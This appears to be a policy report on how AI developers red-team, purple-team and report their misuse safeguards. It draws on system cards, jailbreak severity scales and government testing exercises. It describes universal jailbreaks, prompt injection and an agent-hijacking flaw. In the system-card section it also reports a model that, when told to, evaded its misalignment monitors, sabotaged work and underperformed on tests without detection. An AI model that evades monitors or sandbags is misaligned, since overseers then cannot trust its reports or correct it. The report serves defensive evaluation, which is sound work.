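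The detection rate is the share of attacks that monitoring flags. It does not count false alarms, which can overwhelm the people who check the flags. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It catches 99 dangerous conversations and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand is real. The detection rate also does not measure what happens after a flag, such as whether anyone reads it. In production, the company cannot calculate the rate because it does not know how many attacks the monitor missed.

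Time to a ban is measured from an attacker's first harmful request, or first flagged one, until the company closes the account. It does not measure what the attacker obtained in the meantime. A ban after two days may be quick enough to disrupt a project that takes months, but it is too late if the first answer contained everything the attacker needed. Time to a ban also does not measure how soon the attacker can return under another name, so Clymer and colleagues measure that separately.

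### What a test that finds nothing can show

If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. For large tests with no successes, the bound is about three divided by the number of attempts.

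Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on how often people attack the service. At that rate, 100,000 similar attempts a year would produce 300 successes. To bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no success.

Independence is also hard to achieve. If the 1,000 attempts are 20 rewordings of each of 50 ideas, and rewordings of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 50 attempts than to 1,000. The upper bound is then about 6%.

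The bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. Real attackers look for methods the testers missed, so the tested attacks are not a random sample of the ones a safeguard will face. A method that nobody on the team considered could work every time, and the 1,000 failed attempts would be no evidence against that.

Similar arithmetic applies to hours. In the earlier invented example of the biology filter, a red team worked for 200 hours without getting a dangerous answer, and an outside laboratory then got one in 30 hours. If successes occur randomly at a steady rate, 200 hours without one supports an average of at least about 67 hours per success (200 ÷ 3). At an average of 67 hours, an equally skilled team would succeed within 30 hours about 36% of the time. The laboratory's result could therefore have been partly luck, and does not necessarily mean that the company's testers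 were poor. To show an average of at least 200 hours per success, a company needs about 600 hours of testing without one.

### Whether layers fail together

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they let through 0.1% if they fail independently and 10% if they all miss the same attacks. The true figure can also lie between the two.

Even a small weakness shared by the layers can spoil the good result. Suppose a company runs 1,000 attacks against each of three layers separately: its refusal training, a filter on replies, and a monitor that can stop a session before the user gets an answer. Each layer misses 100 attacks.

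Suppose a test runs 1,000 attacks against three layers of safeguards. Fifty of the attacks beat every layer, and each layer independently misses another 50 of the remaining 950. Each layer then misses 10% of the attacks, so if all their misses were independent, about 0.1% of attacks would get through all three. Instead, slightly more than 50 get through, or about 5%, which is fifty times that estimate.

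Separate component tests cannot distinguish these cases, because all three produce scores of 10%, 10% and 10%. The scores show what share of attacks each layer missed, but not whether the layers missed the same ones. To find out, testers have to run the same attacks against every layer and record which layers stopped each one. This is easier in purple-team exercises, where the defenders share their logs. The result still holds only for the attacks tested. In an end-to-end test, an attacker who gets past one layer can keep adjusting the attack until it also gets past the next, and so may find a shared weakness that a fixed list of attacks would miss.

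There are good reasons to expect some overlap in what the layers miss. A company may train its model and filters on the same examples of dangerous requests, so every layer may miss a topic that its experts overlooked. Language is another possible cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports emerging evidence that safety performance can be worse outside English, but says it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both are responsible. If both get worse in the same language, an attacker can weaken both by switching to it.

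The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that developers know which one to repair. Component tests are good for this purpose, but multiplying their results together is misleading.

### Why adaptive attackers find more, and why results lapse

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes red teaming from benchmark tests partly by the back-and-forth between the human expert and the model. During that exchange, a refusal may show the expert which part of a request triggered it, and a partial answer may show that the attack is getting closer to working.

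If there were 10,000 ways of asking for something dangerous and ten of them worked, a static test of 500 chosen at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. If an adaptive attacker could use each reply to rule out half of the remaining options, only about ten would be left after ten replies. Real replies are much less informative, but even weak hints can save an attacker a great deal of work.

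Static tests are also weak because developers can train against them, deliberately or by accident. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, and it takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. Clymer and colleagues forbid their hypothetical developer to train on the red team's prompts, except through the routine patching it would also do in response to customers' jailbreaks.

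Static tests are still useful for comparisons. If a company runs the same prompts before and after an update and gets a worse score, the update probably caused the decline. A worse result from a human red team could instead mean that the testers have become more skilled. A company needs static tests to detect changes and adaptive tests to estimate how much protection remains.

Either kind of result describes the system on the day of the test. Anthropic says it deliberately set its filters for Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that it made this "safety margin" larger than for earlier models. It also says the filters may change as it gets feedback. If Anthropic narrowed the margin after customers complained, the results of an earlier test would overstate the protection the filters now provide.

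A more capable model can make a result obsolete even if the filter stays the same, as in the biology example. A new product feature may give attackers an untested way to send requests. In the example safety case, the developer updates its models and filters every 24 hours, so any test longer than a day covers more than one version of the system, which is one reason to test continuously.

A finding that a safeguard fails can remain valid for longer than a finding that it works. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Old attacks are therefore worth retesting after every update, although passing does not show that the system can withstand new ones.

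### Grading the severity of jailbreaks

A success rate gives equal weight to a jailbreak that unlocks one minor answer and a jailbreak that unlocks almost everything a model can do. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scheme for telling them apart. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the scheme grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. It is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws and decide which to fix first.

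Anthropic had published its own draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it. The draft shows in detail how such grading can work. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for help that would be useful even to experts.
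- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same method works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret gets zero.

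The scores together determine a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum, which reviewers can raise if, for instance, a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

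Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored highly for capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw and the model's help is no longer useful to an attacker. Grades should therefore be dated, as test results should. A grade may also have to rise if a secret method leaks.

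These schemes would make jailbreak reports more informative, especially if the reports also gave the hours spent finding each jailbreak. But they grade only the jailbreaks that someone has found, so a company that hardly tests its safeguards could still have a reassuring list. People could also still dispute the scores. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the findings are. A common scale would at least show whether FAR.AI and the developers disagree about how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how widely it works or how easy it is to use.

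## What developers report about testing their own safeguards

Outsiders learn how much testing a company does mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model.

The ideal figure would be the share of developers' listed safeguards against severe risks that someone has attacked end to end in production. Two studies of company reports address closely related questions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, looked at which companies tested their models both with and without safeguards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored how fully companies described their tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Neither study gives this share, which would be hard to calculate across companies because they divide up their safeguards in different ways. However,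 the safeguards listed and tested in one detailed card can be counted.

### Twelve safeguards in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the card covers safeguards at length. Its safeguards section is a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI's leadership used in deciding to release the model.

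In the table, "not reported" means that OpenAI published no result for that kind of test in the card's account of its safeguards, whether or not it ran one. The table doesn't use "not tested" because OpenAI did not say, for any of the twelve, that it had run no test.

| Risk | Safeguard | Tested alone | Attacked together with other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Refusal training | OpenAI attacked the model without filters; it refused 98.2% of the most severe requests | Yes |
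| | Misuse monitor | OpenAI ran hard cases offline; about as good as GPT-5.5's monitor | Yes |
| | Account restrictions and bans | Not reported | Not reported |
| | Vetted access | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cyber misuse | Refusal training | OpenAI attacked the model without filters; it refused 91.5% of requests | Yes |
| | Misuse monitor | OpenAI ran hard cases offline; about as good as GPT-5.5's monitor | Yes |
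| | Account restrictions and bans | Not reported | Not reported |
| | Vetted access | Not reported (OpenAI measured only its usefulness to defenders) | Not reported |
| Harmful acts by the model itself | Alignment training | OpenAI set a trap for the model with cyber safeguards off; it never took the bait | Not reported |
| | Misalignment monitor | OpenAI told the model to evade the internal version; it sometimes succeeded | Not reported |
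| All of these | Protection of model weights | Not reported | Not reported |
| | Isolation of research systems | OpenAI tests the boundaries automatically; result not reported | Not reported |

Six of the twelve safeguards have a published result from a test of that safeguard alone. In three of those tests, two of refusal training and one of the misalignment monitor, an attacker tried to defeat the safeguard. The other three used fixed cases or a trap. OpenAI tests the isolation of its research systems but gives no result, and the card does not report how well the remaining five safeguards withstand attack.

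No one has published the result of an end-to-end attack on a safeguard in production, where the attacker would also have to pass access checks and avoid a ban. OpenAI writes that it continues testing after release, so it may have unpublished results.

These figures describe one card from September. They do not cover OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed in November, or any card from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Splitting the safeguards differently would also change the fractions. The finding that OpenAI publishes results for the layers that check text, but none for the layers that check customers, seems more reliable than the exact numbers.

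Part of the reason is probably practical. A company can run thousands of prompts through a filter overnight, but to test its vetting it would have to pay people to apply under false identities or take over a real customer's account. Yet OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and its own figures show how useful one could be to an attacker. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that shows a security flaw is real) with standard access, and 92% with the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders. OpenAI requires individual defenders to turn on extra account security, but it does not report how well this keeps intruders out.

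The isolation of research systems is a similar case. In a test of hacking ability, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets built around software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software because further barriers surround it. This reassurance depends on those barriers holding, but OpenAI gives no test results for them.

### What the single-layer scores mean

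Astra refused 98.2% of the severe biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. OpenAI had used attacker models to write prompts that would beat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Attacks tailored to one model tend to work less well on another, even if the other is no safer, so the scores may overstate the improvement.

Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with Sol fair. A better comparison would let attackers adapt to each model. OpenAI also ran a test closer to this, in which attackers adjusted to the model's replies over several turns and the model succeeded only if it withstood every attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models.

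The misuse monitor has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the reply. OpenAI tested the monitor on borderline conversations from real traffic, cases its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and invented examples. The "end-to-end performance" it reports covers both stages of the monitor, but not the whole route from opening an account to getting harmful help. This matters when comparing system cards, because the same phrase can describe a test of one component.

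The misalignment monitor has the weakest result in the table. It reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if the model seems to be acting against instructions. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its internal monitors, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI modelled the customer version on the internal one, so the customer version may well have the same weakness. Astra did this only when instructed, and it broke safety rules less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's other tests.

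### Attacks on several layers at once

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes what the industry regards as emerging good practice. Developers test safeguards alone and together, and consider how easily someone could get round them, whether one still protects users when another fails, and how they perform in different products. They can use internal teams, outside red teams, researcher access programmes, bug bounties, and exercises that set attackers against defenders.

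OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards together by replaying old jailbreaks, trying systematic variations on known attacks, and running automated searches for new ones. The old cyber jailbreaks and the variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and is still testing them. It does not report how many jailbreaks it found, how much help they gave, or how many still worked after it added the countermeasures.

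Part of this search on Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours of computing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 hours looking for universal jailbreaks. Astra did not necessarily receive less testing, because its figure covers only one measured part of the work and excludes the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers are more efficient. The number of hours the search ran before finding its first new jailbreak would be more useful.

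Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards. OpenAI gave them an interface that showed which stage of the defences had blocked a request, which made their job easier than a real attacker's. OpenAI's criteria sensibly require a jailbreak both to unlock prohibited behaviour and to leave the model capable enough for its help to matter. The firms found no jailbreak that met these criteria. But OpenAI does not name the firms or say how many hours they worked, so it is hard to tell how much their failure proves.

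OpenAI's own search found jailbreaks, and the four firms found none. This may be because OpenAI's attackers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. If so, the firms' result is weak evidence about flaws that take inside knowledge to find. Or the firms may have tested the system after OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks it found, in which case their result is evidence that the fixes worked.

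SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, using its own set of requests. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that substantive answers to requests it thought should be refused vary in how risky they are.

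In OpenAI's own test of refusals, without the filters, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, which have both harmless and harmful uses. The two organisations used different requests and probably apply different criteria. An outside list of requests is an easy way to catch topics that both a company's testers and its filter designers have overlooked.

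OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from the filters so that the two would be less likely to miss the same things. This was a useful step, but it is unclear whether it worked, because OpenAI gives no figure for how often the same attack gets past both.

### Details that change what a test shows

The four firms used a testing interface, and OpenAI does not say whether it could ban their accounts during the test. If it could not, real attackers face an obstacle that the firms did not, and the live service may be safer than it appeared in the test.

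Some products also have weaker protection than others. OpenAI does not apply the misalignment monitor to Astra in its Chat Completions API, one of the ways software developers connect to its models. OpenAI says this is because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests in the Responses API, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation, because the requests carry no lasting identifier. If a company that builds an app on Astra does not attach an identifier for each user, OpenAI will also find it harder to stop one attacker without affecting the app's other users.

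On 29 September, 26 days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an appendix on Dots, new always-on agents that run on Astra. Tests of the chat service cannot show how the safeguards perform in these agents, so OpenAI would have to repeat the tests on Dots.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a filter can change after release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the model had returned with a new classifier after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks that jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". This figure comes from a component test against one known attack. It was the right test to run first, but it can't show how the classifier handles attacks that Anthropic has not seen. Even the known attack may still get through if someone can retry it many times.

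Five weeks later, Anthropic relaxed a different filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Most of the requests that now get through are presumably harmless, but a red-team result from launch day cannot confirm that.

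The result also depends on what happens after the filter blocks a request. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, instead of refusing them. If Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with a model more capable in biology, a blocked user would get more help even though the filter had not changed.

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, while it was still improving the cyber classifiers, and set them to block some harmless requests in the meantime. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of Anthropic's draft scale, so this does not rule out less serious ones. Anthropic has also published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Such a list helps testers, because without one a company can dismiss any awkward finding as out of scope.

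SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has the clearest example of a fault that a developer fixed and an outsider retested. SecureBio received several versions of the model on 26 October, some with filters and some without. In one test, it asked for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier models had refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

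All the versions with production safeguards had refused the task from the start. Someone who tested only the complete system would have recorded a perfect score and missed that one of its layers had almost stopped working. Anyone who found a way past the filters would have faced almost no other protection.

### Bug bounties on live products

A bug bounty can resemble a real attack more closely than most company tests do, because many people with different ideas can try the actual product. One Anthropic system card includes a live bug bounty among its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The bounty covered several of the ways people use the model. But prompt injection mainly threatens the user, so a good result is not evidence about whether the filters meant to stop users from making weapons work.

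Anthropic has also used a bounty to test its chemical and biological filters. In its roadmap, Anthropic made this bounty the standard for its internal testers.

To judge a bounty, readers need to know what counts as a break, how large the prize is, how many hours participants spent and how many breaks they found. The number of participants can overstate the effort. If 100 people each give up after two hours, they have done 200 hours of work in total, no more than the single red team in the biology example. The prize matters because skilled people have other uses for their time, and a working jailbreak may be worth more to a criminal than to the company. Participants may also need a promise that the company won't ban them, in which case the bounty does not test bans either.

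### Testing a model before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI argued in July 2025 that companies should publish two kinds of test results for each model. Tests run before safeguards are added measure what the model could do for someone who jailbreaks it, retrains it or steals its weights. Tests run afterward measure whether the protected model refuses dangerous requests, including when someone attacks it.

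Results from tests with and without safeguards are each misleading on their own. A model may seem safe with safeguards only because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and the same safeguards may fail on a more capable successor. If a company publishes only the results without safeguards, readers learn how bad a failure could be but not how likely one is.

Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing four models that are now obsolete. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using chemistry questions harmless enough to avoid a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

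| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only their knowledge is measured. Measuring only refusals makes o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a jailbreak of o1 would have given an attacker more knowledge. The paper sets cut-offs at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and describes both as arbitrary.

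They also found that companies differed in which results they published. Anthropic had published results only from versions of Claude that refused less than usual, and Google had published results only from the protected Gemini 1.5. OpenAI had published both kinds for o1.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, so comparing the two shows roughly what the safeguards do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In tests of the earlier version 5, Anthropic found that Mythos was far better than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at tasks such as developing exploits. Fable scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters detected the cyber tasks and passed them to that model.

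This comparison shows that the filters detect undisguised cyber tasks. An attacker would disguise the tasks, so it also matters how much of the lost ability a jailbreak restores. Anthropic covers this separately, by having its own staff and outsiders red-team the cyber safeguards.

OpenAI published parts of all three results for Astra on ExploitBench. The model earned the maximum score, though OpenAI suspects it remembered some of the flaws from its training. With safeguards on, old jailbreaks produced no successful exploits. OpenAI gives no score for the new jailbreaks it found. This is the most important gap, because a jailbreak that restored 5% of the model's ability would be a nuisance, while one that restored 95% would make the safeguards nearly worthless.

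One argument against publishing the "before" results in full is that criminals can use them to identify the models most worth attacking. Bowen and colleagues partly allow for this by asking companies to disclose, at a minimum, only whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. They treat disclosing the raw scores as a further step that companies should consider.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

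Critics often say that companies publish scores in system cards and declare the risk acceptable without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. Reed and colleagues found some support for this criticism when they checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist that covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Two researchers scored most of the tests independently, and the companies had a chance to object.

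Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one company, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No company gave an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier, multiple-choice version of a virology test and reported that both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio later used the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

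The study is limited as evidence about safeguards because it covers only three reports, all from companies that were then among the most open, and leaves out red teaming. But its complaint about missing conditions also applies to the Astra card. OpenAI gives indicative thresholds for its tests of biological ability, such as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none for its safeguards. Readers know that Astra refused 82.9% of SecureBio's harmful requests and that OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, but they can't tell whether a rate of 70% would have stopped the release. Without a stated target, even good results do not validate the safeguards in the sense used here.

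Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is easier to argue with. Its section on misalignment consists of numbered claims, each with a rough likelihood, so a sceptic can pick the claim that seems weakest and ask for the evidence. One claim is that catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which is a modest claim for a company to make about its own safeguards. The section also covers evaluations of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Its main argument ends with a review by Claude, which is not independent because it is Anthropic's own model.

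Companies have good reasons to hold some details back. OpenAI's public card leaves out anything that might help attackers, including the three biological attack scenarios OpenAI tests its safeguards against, though it showed those scenarios to selected outside experts. Published test questions can also lose their value, because they may end up in the training data of later models. To accommodate both concerns, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question, with parts blacked out if necessary. They also gave companies credit for withholding sensitive details if a third party vouched for them.

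These reasons don't cover everything companies leave out. A working jailbreak, the exact rules of a filter or a list of the topics it handles badly would help an attacker, but it is hard to see how it would help one to know how many hours the four firms worked, whether OpenAI could ban them, or which products they tested. OpenAI has already published more sensitive facts than these, including that one of its APIs has no misalignment monitoring and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors.

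A more likely drawback of openness is embarrassment. If customers and journalists punish only the companies that publish their failures, companies will publish less. This is a reason to require every developer to report the same basic facts about its tests, so that the most candid company does not look the least safe.

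## Purple-team testing, in which attackers and defenders work together

In purple-team testing, attackers look for weaknesses, defenders fix them, and the attackers test again, with both sides working together throughout. SecureBio and OpenAI followed the same steps when SecureBio found that an early version of one OpenAI model rarely refused a dangerous request with its filters off. OpenAI changed the model, and SecureBio tested it again. The name comes from computer security, where attackers are the red team and defenders are the blue team.

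### How European banks use it

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU, a framework under which specialists attack the live systems of banks and other financial firms. EU law requires significant banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The ECB first issued advice on purple teaming in August 2022. By then firms had completed more than 75 tests and were asking how to include cooperation between attackers and defenders, according to the ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022).

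The ECB explains that at first only a small control team inside the bank knows about each test, so the defenders, called the blue team, respond as they would to criminals. This secret phase lasts at least twelve weeks. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), the attackers and defenders must then hold a purple-team exercise within ten weeks. They may repeat the attack step by step, try attacks they had no time for, or discuss what would have happened if an attack had gone further.

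The purple-team exercise follows the secret phase and does not replace it, because once the blue team knows about a test, nobody can measure whether it would have noticed the attack on its own. Teams may cooperate earlier only as a last resort and with the test manager's agreement, for example if the blue team has uncovered the test or is about to shut down a critical service in response. The test manager advises all sides and can invalidate a test that breaks the framework's rules.

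The most useful part of the guidance for AI developers is its list of what can go wrong when an attack succeeds:

- The attack left no trace in the defenders' logs.
- The logs recorded it, but nobody detected it.
- It triggered an alert that staff handled badly.
- Staff responded, but the response did not work.
- The response closed the route, but the attackers still reached their goal.

These failures need different repairs. Retraining the invented biology filter, for instance, would not have helped with the alert that nobody read.

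The ECB also describes a technique called "catch-and-release". If the blue team keeps catching the attackers late in a test, it reports what it has detected, and the red team confirms whether the activity is part of the test. If it is, the blue team unblocks the account or machine so that the attack can continue. The bank learns both that it can detect the attack and what would happen if it didn't. An AI company can do much the same by suspending account bans during a test and recording when each ban would have happened.

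### One cycle for an AI safeguard

Adapted to an AI product, one cycle has seven steps, each of which should leave a record that someone else can check.

| Step | What the teams do | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the harm and target | Choose the harm, the attacker, the product and the result that counts as failure | A dated target that nobody can adjust afterwards |
| Share inside knowledge | Give testers the filter's rules and design, its live scores and access to logs | A list of what the testers knew and which safeguards were off |
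| Attack | Try to get harmful help, recording failures as well as successes | Hours, attempts and working attacks |
| Compare logs | Match each attack with the records of every layer | Which layers blocked, flagged or missed each attack, and what staff did |
| Fix | Repair each fault or decide to accept it | A change record with reasons |
| Retest | Repeat the old attacks and a set of harmless requests | Results before and after, with version numbers |
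| Try unseen attacks | Use attacks that the defenders have not seen | An estimate of how far the fix extends beyond known attacks |

Testers may also need a version of the model without safeguards. They can develop an attack against it first, then add the protections one at a time. They can also use the unprotected model as a baseline for measuring how much of the model's ability a jailbreak preserves.

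Comparing the logs can show whether layers fail together. Gray Swan's testers made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5, and 277 (0.98%) succeeded. OpenAI grouped the successes into six kinds and checked ten of each against the monitor that reads the model's replies. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged the other two to be grading mistakes. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what the model's refusals miss, at least when attackers have not refined their attacks against both layers.

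The last step, testing the repair on attacks the engineers haven't seen, is the easiest to skip. Suppose testers find 40 attacks that get past a biology filter, each using a different idea. They give 20 to the engineers and withhold the other 20. After the repair, the filter blocks all 20 known attacks but only eight of the withheld ones. The perfect score shows that the engineers fixed what they saw, but the result on the withheld attacks suggests that about 60% of comparable ideas still work. With only 20 withheld attacks, the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

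The sealed attacks have to use different ideas from the shared ones. If they were just rewordings of the shared attacks, the filter would probably block most of them and the repair would look better than it was. Once the engineers have studied a sealed set, they need a new one for the next cycle, preferably from new people.

### What the government testers found

In the best-documented joint exercises on AI safeguards, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies described the exercises on 12 September 2025, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

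The governments' statements are brief. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the testers benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings, so most of the public record comes from the companies.

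| Testers and system | Time spent | Faults found | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent | Four rounds; hours not reported | Seven universal attacks | OpenAI patched all seven and planned further tests |
| AISI: biology safeguards of GPT-5 | Part of work from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which beat every layer | OpenAI was still patching that one at release |
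| CAISI: security of ChatGPT Agent | Not reported | Two flaws that, combined with another attack, worked about half the time | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| CAISI and AISI: Anthropic's filters | About a year; hours not reported | Several universal jailbreaks, among other flaws | Anthropic patched some flaws and restructured its safeguards in response to one jailbreak |

ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. AISI found the seven universal attacks while testing an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. OpenAI then found that the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

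OpenAI gave AISI safeguard prototypes, models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and its monitors' written reasoning. It also switched off selected safeguards, including account bans, so that AISI could examine parts of the system separately. During the collaboration, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or trained its filters.

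Testing the whole product revealed a fault that a component test would easily miss. In some configurations, harmful material could enter or leave the product without passing through moderation. Even a filter with a perfect score on its test set would not have caught this material, because the service never sent it the text.

Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI similar access, including the filters' live scores, its own list of known weaknesses and models with levels of protection ranging from none to full. The teams were in touch daily at critical times. Anthropic considered one jailbreak serious enough to rebuild the safeguard's architecture so that it would resist the whole class of attack. Rebuilding is a stronger response than patching, but Anthropic did not publish results from before and after the change.

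CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged in. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI agent. Because the finding concerns protecting users from attackers, it provides little evidence about the biology safeguards, but it does show why a fault that seems harmless in one component may still need fixing. It is also one of the few results from testing a released product.

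None of these accounts includes the result of an outside retest of a particular fix. The closest is OpenAI's report that AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and triggered many flags while developing one.

### Later rounds

AISI has kept finding jailbreaks as the models have changed. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI updated the safeguards in response, but AISI could not verify whether the final version worked.

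AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI explains in the card that serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one must put in rapidly increasing effort. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

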